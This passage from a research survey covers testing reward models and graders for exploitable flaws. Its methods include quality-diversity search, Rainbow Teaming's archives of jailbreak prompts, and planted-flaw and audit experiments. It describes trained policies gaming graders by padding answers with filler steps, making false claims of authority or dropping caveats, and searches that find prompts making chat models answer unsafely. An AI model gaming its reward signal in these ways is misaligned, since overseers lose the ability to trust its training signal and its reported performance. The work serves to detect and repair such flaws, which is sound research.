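A more serious problem arises when the search adapts. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and generate variations of them, so the probability of reaching a given error changes during the search. Böhme initially found that the ecological estimators worked reasonably well for such a fuzzer, in tests on six programs totaling 8.2 months of fuzzing. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that estimators designed for nonadaptive fuzzers substantially underestimate the risk of adaptive ones. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might have needed to run the fuzzer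 orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. The researchers developed new estimators to account for the changing probabilities.

Researchers are still working out when the simpler estimates become safe to use. One proposal is to wait until singletons are no more common than kinds seen twice, on the theory that feedback has little further effect by then. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this by comparing adaptive with random fuzzers and by using artificial programs whose reachable code they know in advance. The rule would not solve the problem of a collapsed policy, because the collapsed policy's sample in the example above already meets it, with no singletons and one kind seen twice, while the wider policy's sample does not.

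A policy in training is an adaptive search too, so an estimate from one checkpoint may soon be out of date. In Prime Intellect's story experiments, for example, the rarest word apparently appeared only once at first, but within 100 steps it was in almost half of all stories. A kind of behavior seen only once in an early sample can become the policy's main behavior once the grader rewards it.

Training differs from fuzzing because it can also make some kinds of behavior rarer. An adaptive fuzzer returns to inputs that reached new code, so its feedback encourages further exploration. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward novelty, so a kind of behavior may disappear before anyone has tested it properly.

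## Using quality-diversity search to widen the test

Someone testing a grader can use a separate search to find test cases instead of relying on the policy in training. The search can generate responses, keep those that differ from earlier finds, and show them to the grader, even if the policy would rarely write them. Quality-diversity search suits this job because it looks for the best example of each of many kinds of response rather than a single overall best.

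### Novelty search

Most search algorithms make small changes to good candidates and keep the changes that raise the score. They get stuck when every route to a better candidate passes through worse ones. Novelty search, a precursor to quality-diversity methods, ignores the score and looks for behaviors far from those it has already found, using a distance the user defines. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, report that novelty search can outperform score-driven search on such deceptive problems but struggles when the space of possible behaviors is very large.

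*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies novelty search to trained policies because a test episode either fails or succeeds, and that result doesn't show how close a success came to failure. A grader that only accepts or rejects gives a search equally little guidance, so the same reasoning supports using quality-diversity search here.

A search that rewards novelty can get stuck on trivial differences. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how a developer, Whidden, trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red by rewarding it for every screen that did not closely match an earlier one. The agent left the first room as hoped, but then stayed in the starting town near some animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly different screens. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem. A search for unusual responses could get stuck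 in the same way on random strings, which all differ from each other but probably test the same weakness.

### How MAP-Elites works

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in full in their 2015 paper, combines variety with a score. It works as follows:

1. Choose a score and a few behavior descriptors, the features in which the results should vary. For robot designs, the score might be speed and the descriptors height and weight.
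2. Divide each descriptor into ranges or categories. Each combination is a cell, and the cells together make up the archive.
3. Generate some random candidates, score them and place each in the cell that fits its descriptors.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a modified copy of the candidate stored there.
5. Score the copy and find its cell. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the occupant, and otherwise discard it.
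6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

The copy may land in a different cell from the original, so a mediocre candidate in one cell can lead to the best candidate in another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together produced better candidates for each cell than searching each one separately.

Two numbers summarize the result. Archive coverage is the share of cells that contain a candidate. The QD score adds up the scores of the stored candidates:

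QD score = Σ score of the candidate in cell c, summed over occupied cells c.

An empty cell may be impossible to fill, or the search may have failed to fill it, and people can guess wrong about which. In another episode from *AI Finds A Way*, researchers sorted the gaits of a simulated humanoid by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that it could not walk with both feet off the ground nearly all the time. After they removed a rule that ended the trial when the robot fell, it lay down and pushed itself along with its hips.

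### A grid for testing a grader

To adapt MAP-Elites to a grader, let the candidates be responses to prompts. One descriptor is the kind of response and the other is the kind of task. The score is

grader's reward − trusted score,

with both on a scale from 0 to 1 and negative differences counted as 0. A correct response that the grader accepts scores about 0, and so does a wrong response that it rejects. Only a response that the grader overrates gets a high score.

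Suppose the search picks a padded answer to a medical question, with a score of 0.4, and rewrites it to rely on a false claim of authority instead of padding. The grader gives the new answer 0.8 and the trusted score is 0.1, so the difference is 0.7. The answer's new cell contains a response with a score of 0.5, which it replaces. After many such steps, the archive might look like this:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Medicine | Summaries |
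|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Padding | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Claim of authority | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Unusual format | 0.2 | Empty | Empty | 0.1 |

Coverage is 14 of 16 cells, or 87.5%, and the QD score is 3.6. A search for the highest score alone would tend to produce many variations of the strongest exploit, the padded mathematics answer. The archive keeps only the highest-scoring variation because they all fall in the same cell. Raising that cell's score from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 0.05 to the QD score, while filling an empty cell with an exploit that scores 0.3 adds 0.3. The claim of authority in medicine also stays in the archive, although a policy trained against this grader might settle on padding and stop making such claims.

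An exploit that works on every task can still fill a whole row of the archive. This usefully shows that the flaw does not depend on the task, but it also makes the archive look more varied than it is.

Coverage counts every cell the search reached, including those where the grader did well. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* therefore reports exploit coverage separately, as the share of cells that contain an exploit. If a score above 0.5 counts as an exploit, exploit coverage here is 2 of 16, or 12.5%. A low score in a cell means only that the search found nothing worse there.

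### Archives of prompts for chat models

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use quality-diversity search to find prompts that make language models misbehave. Its archive had 100 cells, one for each pairing of ten risk categories with ten prompt styles. At each step, a language model rewrote a stored prompt to fit a chosen cell, usually one whose existing prompt was weak. The chat model under test answered the new prompt, and a language-model judge decided whether the answer was more unsafe than the one the existing prompt had produced. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against two Llama models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

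They also searched for trivia questions that a small chat model would get wrong, using a larger model's answers for comparison. This is closer to testing a grader because the search needs a more reliable model to compare against. Building on earlier questions filled 97% of the archive's cells, compared with 90% when the search wrote every question from scratch. The questions also overlapped less in wording, with a self-BLEU of 0.50 instead of 0.60.

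A full archive can be repetitive. Samvelyan and colleagues discarded rewrites that were too similar to the original prompt, about 24% of the total. Without this filter, the share of successful prompts in the safety archive rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused very similar prompts in many cells. Measuring coverage would not have revealed this repetition, since every cell was filled.

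One of their results bears on how to retest a system after a repair. After they trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts in 12 archives, the success rate of 300 prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the repaired model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked. The held-out prompts came from searches against the old model, so they measured how well the repair handled the old model's weaknesses. Developers who retest a repaired grader only on saved exploits could likewise overestimate its robustness.

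Archives also transfer unevenly between models. On average, prompts worked about half as often on other models as on the model used to find them, but prompts found with Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2-chat 7B only 1% of the time. An archive built against one grader may therefore reveal little about another.

Later work has tried to make the attacking model itself more varied. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained several specialized attackers, rewarded them for producing assigned combinations of risk and style, and stored training examples in a MAP-Elites archive. They report a 25.97% higher QD score and 27.63% higher coverage than earlier methods, including ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of this advantage is expected, because they trained the attackers on the categories that both measures count.

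In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) ran a much smaller search on four chat models. The archive had 216 cells (three descriptors with six values each), and the search filled only 36. Coverage stopped growing at about generation 20 of 30. Mitra interprets this as convergence, but coverage would also plateau if the mutations could not reach the remaining cells.

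### Comparisons with random search

A varied archive is weak evidence for quality-diversity search if random search would have produced one too. *Diverse Prompts* (Santos, Julia and Nascimento, 2025) compared MAP-Elites with random search on ordinary prompts for seven reasoning tasks and four language models. The descriptors were the number of worked examples in the prompt and the number of reasoning steps it asked for. In 21 of 28 runs, MAP-Elites filled over 60% of the cells with prompts that scored above 55%, while random search did so in 6 of 28.

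The difference was statistically significant on only two of the seven tasks. The threshold was also low, since most tasks had two possible answers and guessing would score about 50%. On a logical deduction task, both methods filled exactly 20% of the cells with good prompts for all four models, probably because only prompts without examples worked well.

These experiments, like most in this field, search for prompts to give to a chat model. Testing a grader instead requires searching for responses and checking the grader's verdict on them. Few studies have used an archive to do this.

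### Archives of responses for graders

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, which revealed the padding exploits described earlier, is the closest published match to the grid above. Its main target was the same step-scoring model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the researchers again averaged its scores. They started from correct solutions to school mathematics problems and applied edits that made the final answer wrong. The archive had 25 cells, covering five kinds of edit at five strengths each. The search rated each candidate by how much the edit raised the grader's score, and an exact comparison of final answers confirmed that the edited solution was wrong.

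With 45 candidates per problem, the search found 44 exploits in 10 of the 25 cells. The largest raised the grader's score by 0.294. Most worked by padding, and simple arithmetic explains why. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, adding m steps with an average score of u changes the overall average by

m / (k + m) × (u − r).

Adding five filler steps that average 0.96 would raise a five-step solution's average score from 0.80 to 0.88. If the grader used the lowest step score instead, adding steps could never raise the solution's score. With that rule, the same search found only one exploit.

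The paper also compared search methods on 54 problems, again with 45 candidates for each.

| Search method | Cells with an exploit | Average best gain per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every cell | 48% | 0.024 |
| Random | 40% | 0.022 |
| MAP-Elites | 40% | 0.021 |
| Highest score only | 18% | 0.009 |

MAP-Elites did no better than random search and slightly worse than trying every cell. This is not surprising for such a small grid. The researchers could also choose the kind and strength of each edit directly. Mouret and Clune had pointed out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a search can step through the descriptors themselves. MAP-Elites should help more when nobody knows in advance which changes lead to which cell.

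The last row matters more for the confound. A search that pursued only the highest score found exploits in fewer than half as many cells as the other searches, with the same grader and budget. Reinforcement learning also pursues reward, so this result supports the concern that it can miss many of a grader's flaws, although the comparison does not involve a trained policy.

Training the grader on a more varied set of exploits did not improve the repair. Training on the archive's exploits reduced the number of problems with an exploit from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4. Training on exploits from random search, or on only the strongest exploits, reduced it to 2. After training on the archive, the largest remaining gain was still about 0.2, down from 0.333. Nearly all the exploits involved padding, so the grader could learn little more from a varied set than from a narrow one.

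Exploit coverage can mislead when it is reported without the size of the gains. On a second grader, from the RLHFlow project, every cell contained an exploit, but the largest gain was only 0.005. A third grader appeared to have no exploits because the software failed to read its scores and returned zero for every response. The researchers excluded that result. Anyone testing a grader should first confirm that the test can detect a known difference.

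The paper also shows why high coverage cannot rule out a single serious flaw. In a simulation with 576 cells, the researchers knew the worst error in each cell and assumed that every cell the search reached would be repaired almost perfectly. Repairing 82% of the cells left a worst error 95% as large as the original one, and repairing 96% left one 62% as large. High coverage limits the average error and the number of bad cells, but it does not limit how large the error in a missed cell can be.

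### Steering a policy toward the grader's mistakes

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model to guide the search for its own errors. A valid find must meet two conditions: the response must clearly be good or clearly be bad, and the reward model must score it the wrong way. To find bad responses with high scores, they train a policy on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad ones. At each position, they consider only the policy's most likely next tokens and choose the one with the highest value of

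reward for the text so far + α · log(probability of the token),

where α controls how much weight fluency gets. They keep the result if the reward model scores it above the preferred response to the same prompt. This is cheaper than training an adversary with reinforcement learning, as Adv-RM does, but it applies the reward model to unfinished text, which such models do not normally score.

In tests on two sets of safety preferences, the method was better than random edits and attribute-based prompting at finding good responses with low scores, but only about as good at finding bad responses with high scores. Accepted errors are bad responses with high scores, so the method's main advantage does not apply to them. The method also has no archive to keep it from returning to the same weakness, and it can use only tokens to which its policy already assigns high probability.

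### What testing by category reveals

A search is not always necessary. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a fixed set of 1,203 response pairs in 13 categories. Each pair has a good response and a flawed one, and the benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the good one higher. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good responses, and a language model produced the flawed versions by adding one chosen flaw while keeping the length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

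The researchers tested eight reward models on 967 of the pairs.

| Reward model | Average | Lowest category | Type of flaw in that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | False or unsupported authority |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% | Answering a different question |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% | Polished style hiding errors |
| FsfairX, 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | Missing caveats |
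| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | Missing caveats |
| InternLM2, 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% | Broken reasoning |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | False or unsupported authority |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% | False or unsupported authority |

Every model had at least one category below 70%, and five had one below the 50% expected from guessing. GRM-Llama-3.2 had a higher average than four of the others but the lowest score in any category: it scored the good response higher in only 21.4% of the pairs whose flawed response had lost its caveats. A policy that rarely dropped caveats would hardly ever test that weakness.

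The professional categories have about 70 test pairs each, so a rate near 60% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Picking the lowest of 13 uncertain rates also makes a model look somewhat worse than it is. Neither problem can explain a rate of 21.4%.

Results by category can also show when a repair does harm elsewhere. The researchers fine-tuned RM-Mistral on three parts ordinary preference data to one part benchmark pairs. Its rate in the weak categories they had targeted rose from 67.9% to 84.1%, but its rate on pairs with polished but faulty responses fell from 71.5% to 64.8%. When they used a ratio of five to one, the rate on these polished but faulty pairs rose to 76.2% instead of falling.

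RewardHackBench does not depend on any policy's current outputs, which makes it useful for comparing graders before and after training. But its pairs are fixed, so when a grader does poorly on some of them, it cannot test new pairs for worse failures, as a search can.

### Cost, realism and the trusted score

MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge this in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* and propose a version that needs fewer. Mitra kept the search to 30 candidates over 30 generations because querying commercial models is expensive. For a grader, each candidate may also need a gold label. Labeling costs almost nothing when a program can compare final answers, but 2,000 expert judgments of medical advice would be expensive.

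The scoring rule makes some labels unnecessary. A candidate's score is the grader's reward minus a nonnegative trusted score, so it cannot exceed the reward. If the reward is 0.6 and the cell's occupant already scores 0.7, the candidate cannot replace the occupant and does not need a label.

The search depends on the accuracy of the trusted score. If that score misses the same flaw as the grader, the difference between them is zero and the search won't find the flaw. If the trusted score wrongly marks down good responses, the search records them as exploits. Suppose it marks 1% of correct responses as wrong. Among 500 correct responses that the grader accepts in one cell, there is a 99% chance of at least one false alarm, and the archive will keep it because the difference between the two scores is large. A second, independent check of the archive's final contents would catch many of these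 false alarms.

Samvelyan and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they searched for prompts that lead models to assist with cyberattacks. The automatic evaluator counted every prompt in the final archives as a success, while human experts counted 80% to 94% of them. For their safety experiments, the researchers used a judge that compares two responses instead of scoring one. They argue that such judges agree better with people and are harder for a search to exploit. They also argue that a numerical score stops distinguishing between candidates once several reach the maximum.

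A coarse score also causes trouble below the maximum. Mitra's scorer looked for refusal phrases and misjudged about 12% of a sample of 50 responses. It gave every stored attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same middling score, so the search had no basis for choosing which attacks to develop.

Finally, a search can find text that no policy would ever write. Using a language model to make the changes, or rewarding likely tokens as Pathmanathan and Huang do, keeps the results closer to ordinary text. But the more closely a search follows one policy's probabilities, the more it misses the same text that policy misses. Checking whether a result matters for real policies requires a separate test.

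### Searching without a fixed grid

A grid includes only the descriptors somebody thought of. The 4-by-4 grid above, for example, has no place for a grader's weakness to responses in another language, and would record such a response under whichever heading seemed closest. Adding descriptors soon becomes impractical, since ten descriptors with five values each make nearly ten million cells. Vassiliades and Mouret describe a version of MAP-Elites that divides the space into irregular regions instead of a grid. This keeps the number of cells manageable, but someone still has to choose the descriptors.

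*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) searches for environments in which a robot policy fails and assigns each one to a cell based on the policy's embedding, a learned vector that summarizes its behavior. The search maximizes a QD score, the sum of the highest failure rate in each occupied cell, so near-copies of one environment count only once. The same idea could work with a grader's internal representation, though these cells are harder to interpret than "padding" or "medicine".

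Another option is to let groups form during the search. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) argues for grouping similar prompts into explicit "species", because most evolutionary searches pursue a single objective and return only one or a few results. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tested this with two measures of similarity and two ways of forming species. They ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run.

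The highest-scoring prompts became less varied in meaning in every combination, and keeping more species did not reliably preserve more variety among them. One combination produced a few large species that mixed unrelated topics. Its grouping method can link prompts in a chain, where each prompt resembles the next but the two ends have little in common. A fixed grid avoids this problem because its cells cannot merge.

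*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model judges and replaces the grid with a growing list of biases, starting with seven known ones. A stronger "teacher" model rewrites wrong responses to appeal to a bias on the list, and the judge under test compares them with correct ones. When the judge chooses wrongly, it has to explain its choice in depth, and the teacher looks for new biases in the explanations. A new bias joins the list if rewriting responses to appeal to it increases the judge's error rate on a separate benchmark.

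The method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges, and these raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Results for three judges from the same family show that the number of biases is a poor measure of robustness.

| Judge | Biases found | Error rate before | Error rate with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
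| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |

The largest judge had the fewest biases, but those biases raised its error rate the most. The smallest judge was already close to guessing, so its error rate had less room to rise. A bias was listed if it increased errors at all, so some of the listed biases may be due to chance.

Other methods look for unknown biases in existing judgments. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, analyzed over 27,000 pairs of responses judged by three language models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an embedding down into a few active features, to find concepts that predict a judge's choices. *RewardExplainer* (2026) needed only 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B to identify six potential ways of exploiting it. Training on data that targeted such weaknesses then improved three reward models'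 results on RewardHackBench.

Neither approach requires a list of suspected flaws, but both depend on the responses in the data. If those come from a narrowed policy, the analysis will miss any feature that the policy has stopped producing.

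## Experiments that separate a sound grader from a narrow policy

Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training logs alone is guaranteed to reveal why a run was quiet. This holds even if the logs contain every prompt, output and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. It also covers anything a program could compute from these records, including entropy, diversity scores and missing-mass estimates.

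### Why the training record is not enough

The proof compares two imaginary runs with the same starting policy, prompts, grader and random choices. In the first run, every output that the grader accepts is correct. In the second, some accepted outputs are wrong. At the first step, both runs draw the same prompt, sample the same output and receive the same verdict, because the verdict depends only on the grader. Both therefore make the same update and begin the second step with the same policy, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The two records are identical, so an alarm computed from the record goes off in both runs or in neither, and its detection rate when errors exist equals its false-alarm rate when there are none.

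Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. The record would be the same if every accepted output had the opposite gold label, so any guess about a particular output would be right under one labeling and wrong under the other. For the same reason, no change to training that relies only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct outputs. This applies to the usual penalty for drifting from a reference policy, which limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

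Moya and colleagues assume a fixed set of prompts and a fixed grader that accepts every correct output, though the limits remain if the grader rejects some correct outputs. In practice, the most important condition is that both labelings stay plausible. A reader who sees the grader accept a lone symbol as the answer to a geometry problem knows that the answer is wrong, which rules out the labeling in which it is correct. Logs can therefore still be useful to someone who reads the outputs, but that reader is supplying gold labels.

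The record shows that a policy has narrowed, but it can't be used to tell whether the outputs the policy stopped producing were errors that the grader would have accepted.

### Audits

An audit supplies the missing information by gold-labeling some of the accepted outputs. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct training. They use the audited errors to estimate which direction of change in the policy's parameters would make accepted errors more common. They remove the part of that direction that would alter the acceptance rate, then subtract the rest from the ordinary update. To a first approximation, this correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, so correct outputs replace the accepted errors it removes.

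The experiment tested the method on a task in which a small language model replaces six digits according to given rules and writes a 12-digit answer. The grader checks only the last two digits. Each prompt includes a hint in which only those two digits are correct, so copying it earns full reward. The figures are averages over five training seeds.

| | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
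| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction, all accepted outputs audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs took about 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. Leaving out the step that protects the acceptance rate made little difference by the end (98.4% correct with full auditing) but slowed early improvement.

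This was an easy case for audits, because accepted errors already made up 39% of the outputs before training. Each run generated only 320 outputs, so an error that the policy makes once in 10,000 outputs would have had a 97% chance of not appearing in a run, leaving an audit nothing to find.

When errors are present but rare, auditors can find more of them by sampling unusual outputs more often. Suppose a log contains 100,000 accepted outputs, of which 1,000 belong to rare kinds, and auditors can label 1,000 outputs in total. Of the rare outputs, 40 are errors, and all the common ones are correct. A uniform sample has a 67% chance of missing all 40 errors. If the auditors instead pick half their sample randomly from the rare kinds, they can expect to find 20.

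To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, each error must count as one divided by its chance of selection. Every rare output had a one-in-two chance, so the 20 errors count as 40, which is the true number. Moya and colleagues use this weighting and state that it requires known selection chances and some chance of selection for every accepted output. Small chances make the estimate noisy. In this example, a single error among the common outputs would count as 198.

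### Changing one thing at a time

Even a perfect audit measures only the grader's errors on outputs from the policy that wrote them. Finding out why those errors are few requires changing one part of the setup and keeping the rest the same.

| Design | What stays the same | If accepted errors become common | If they stay rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a known flaw in the grader | Starting policy, prompts, training recipe | Such a run can expose flaws that are this easy to reach | A quiet run is weak evidence of soundness |
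| Score another policy's outputs | Grader, prompts | The first policy was not producing the outputs that fool the grader | The grader is sound on this policy's outputs too |
| Train a fresh policy against the frozen grader | Grader, prompts | The grader is unsafe to reuse | One more policy failed to find a flaw |
| Fine-tune the policy to produce suspect outputs | Grader, prompts, training recipe | The flaw is real, and rarity was hiding it | The grader rejects these outputs, or they earn too little advantage to spread |

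All four need gold labels. The planted flaw needs the fewest, because whoever planted it can often detect its exploitation with a simple program.

### Planting a known flaw

A planted flaw is a positive control, meaning that a working test must detect it. In the CHERRL experiments of Wang and colleagues, the policy did not exploit two of the planted preferences, so those controls failed. Those runs could not have ruled out other biases that were equally hard for the policy to reach.

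A planted flaw only shows whether training can find flaws that the starting policy triggers about as often, so it is more useful to test several flaws of different rarity. Suppose developers plant three flaws, each in a separate run, and the starting policy triggers them once in 100, once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 outputs. If the policy learns to exploit only the first two, then finding no exploits in another run with the same recipe is some evidence against unplanted flaws that the starting policy triggers at least once in 1,000 outputs. This assumes that the grader would reward those flaws as reliably as the planted ones. The result is hardly any evidence about rarer flaws. Each planted flaw needs its own run because the first exploit to spread can crowd out the others.

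An experiment has to measure the acceptance rate on the text that the policy will produce. Lyu and colleagues audited their graders on the exact strings they had seeded because a grader's acceptance rate for one string could differ from its average for the exploit family by up to 67 percentage points.

*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) describes a naturally occurring case of a flawed grader with clean logs. The grader was a program that ran tests on submitted code and returned the share that passed. The researchers found two flaws in it, one of which could cause text printed by the submitted code to be mistaken for the test summary. They then searched five training logs for signs that the policy had used either flaw, and found none. Average reward had moved between 0.46 and 0.73 without the sudden jump that a newly discovered exploit tends to produce. They learned of the flaws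 from the grader itself, not the logs, which would have looked just as clean if the grader had been sound. A planted flaw of similar difficulty would have indicated whether the policy in these runs could find one.

### Testing the grader on other policies

The policy swap that takes the least work reuses existing outputs. An evaluator runs the frozen grader on outputs from an earlier checkpoint, from the same policy at a higher temperature, or from another model, then gold-labels a sample of the outputs the grader accepts. Earlier checkpoints are probably a better source than higher temperature, which added little variety in Zhou and Li's Countdown experiments.

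Existing outputs may still be too easy a test of the grader. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, points out that a grader can agree with people on ordinary behavior and still fail on the behavior that training pushes a policy toward. It says nobody has yet measured this for robots. A harder test is to freeze the grader and train a new policy against it from scratch.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested learned reward models in small simulated environments whose true reward they knew. They first trained an agent while a reward model learned from comparisons between pieces of the agent's behavior. They then froze the reward model, trained a second, randomly initialized agent on it, and measured that agent's true reward.

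One environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers trained the first agent for between one million and eight million total steps in the first stage, but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the first agent did better and the second agents did worse. Each setting had ten reward models and five second agents per model, so this result does not depend on a single run.

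McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the reward model from the eight-million-step run overfitted to good behavior and then gave poor guidance to an untrained agent. Nearly all the behavior in that run's comparison data was good, while the data from the shorter runs also covered poor and mediocre behavior. This explanation resembles the concern about co-training on a narrowing policy. However, they did not test it by changing the data directly, and the effect did not appear in their simpler environments. A second agent may also fail because the reward model gives it too little guidance, even if no wrong behavior earns high reward.

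Their other main experiment isolates a difference between graders. The environment has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agents mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room. When the reward model was a single neural network, some second agents did much better than the first agents, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no true reward. When the reward model was the average of five networks, every second agent did at least as well as the first. Single networks sometimes gave very high rewards to unfamiliar places, and averaging reduced these mistakes.

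The first agents, which were trained alongside the reward models, performed about equally well with either kind. The difference between the two kinds appeared only with new policies, so an evaluation using only the first agents would have missed it.

A new policy from a different model family tests the grader more broadly than another run from the same base model, which may narrow in the same way and miss the same errors. Similarly, the last adversary in Adv-RM may have failed because it kept searching the same region.

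Fine-tuning a policy to produce suspect outputs is more direct, since it doesn't depend on the policy finding them. Lyu and colleagues used this method to show that a grader that looked sound was exploitable. Their unseeded controls are worth copying because fine-tuning can change more than the intended behavior. Their check on the resulting propensities is also worth copying; these rose with the seeded dose in every checkpoint and problem pool. An exploit that spreads after such fine-tuning shows that the flaw exists, but not how soon an ordinary policy would find it.

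### Splitting a fall in errors between grader and policy

In co-training, the policy and grader both change, so each comparison above covers only one of the two changes. Researchers can cover both by saving the policy and grader at the start and end of training and scoring every combination. Here are invented on-policy error rates for two runs.

| | Run A, wide policy (start) | Run A, narrow policy (end) | Run B, wide policy (start) | Run B, narrow policy (end) |
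|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 12% | 2% | 12% | 9% |
| New grader | 9% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Ordinary monitoring covers only the old grader with the wide policy and the new grader with the narrow one. In both runs, the first pairing gives 12% and the second gives 1%, a fall of 11 percentage points.

In run A, changing the grader lowers the rate by 3 points with the wide policy and 1 point with the narrow policy, an average of 2. Changing the policy lowers it by 10 points with the old grader and 8 with the new one, an average of 9. The two averages add up to the total drop of 11 points. In run B, the averages are 9 points for the grader and 2 for the policy. Averaging is a convention for sharing credit when the order of the changes matters, so the four cells should be published along with the split. The most useful cell for anyone reusing the new grader is the one that pairs it with the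 wide policy, where the error rate is 9% in run A and 2% in run B.

Filling the four cells takes only two sets of gold labels, because a label depends on the output and not on which grader scored it. With 1,000 labeled outputs from each policy, both graders can score all 2,000. Scoring the same outputs also makes the comparison between graders more precise. Suppose that in run A, the old grader wrongly accepts 120 of the wide policy's outputs, and the new grader rejects 40 of those but wrongly accepts 10 others. The standard error of the 3-point improvement is then 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 if each grader had scored a separate sample.

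Totals can hide changes in which problems a policy solves. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, two checkpoints of one policy solved the same number of problems, although three problems had gone from failure to success and three from success to failure.

The policy's share of the fall still mixes learning with narrowing. An accepted error requires a wrong output and a grader that accepts it, so the rate is

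share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts.

Suppose that in run A the wide policy is wrong 60% of the time and the old grader accepts 20% of its wrong outputs, which gives the 12%. The narrow policy is wrong 40% of the time and the old grader accepts 5% of its wrong outputs, which gives the 2%. If we again average over both orders, greater accuracy accounts for 2.5 points of the fall and a different mix of wrong outputs accounts for 7.5. The confound lies in those 7.5 points. Counting the kinds of wrong output at each checkpoint would help to show whether the mix had narrowed or only shifted.

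Every cell should use the same prompts. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a similar grid for two models trained together, one that searches for evidence and one that answers questions from it. For one of the rewards compared, checkpoints that ranked in a certain order in the overall results largely lost that order on a fixed set of questions.

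Cross-scoring shows which errors each grader accepts, but not how a policy would respond to training against that grader. *RHyVE* (2026) addresses this by copying a policy at one checkpoint, training each copy briefly against a different reward, and evaluating all the copies in the same way. The copies share their exploration history and optimizer state, so neither can explain a difference between them. The method finds the reward that suits the policy at that checkpoint. If it were used to compare an old grader with a new one, the result might favor neither when the policy is narrow, because its copies would rarely produce the outputs on which the graders disagree. Copies of an earlier checkpoint, when the policy was more diverse, would make a better test.

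### A policy that could not learn

A policy can narrow so far that training against any grader has no effect. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a study designed to measure how much harm flawed graders do. Their models explained decisions made by access rules, which allow or block a request based on features such as the user's role. Each request had ten features with 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features settled each decision. The true reward was high when an explanation cited those features and few others, and the researchers could compute it for every training output.

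One flawed grader rewards explanations for citing enough features to settle the decision and does not penalize irrelevant ones. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained against it for 150 steps learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. Its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the grader gave it 0.940. Two control runs trained on the true reward reached 0.871 on average, which shows that the policy could improve under this recipe.

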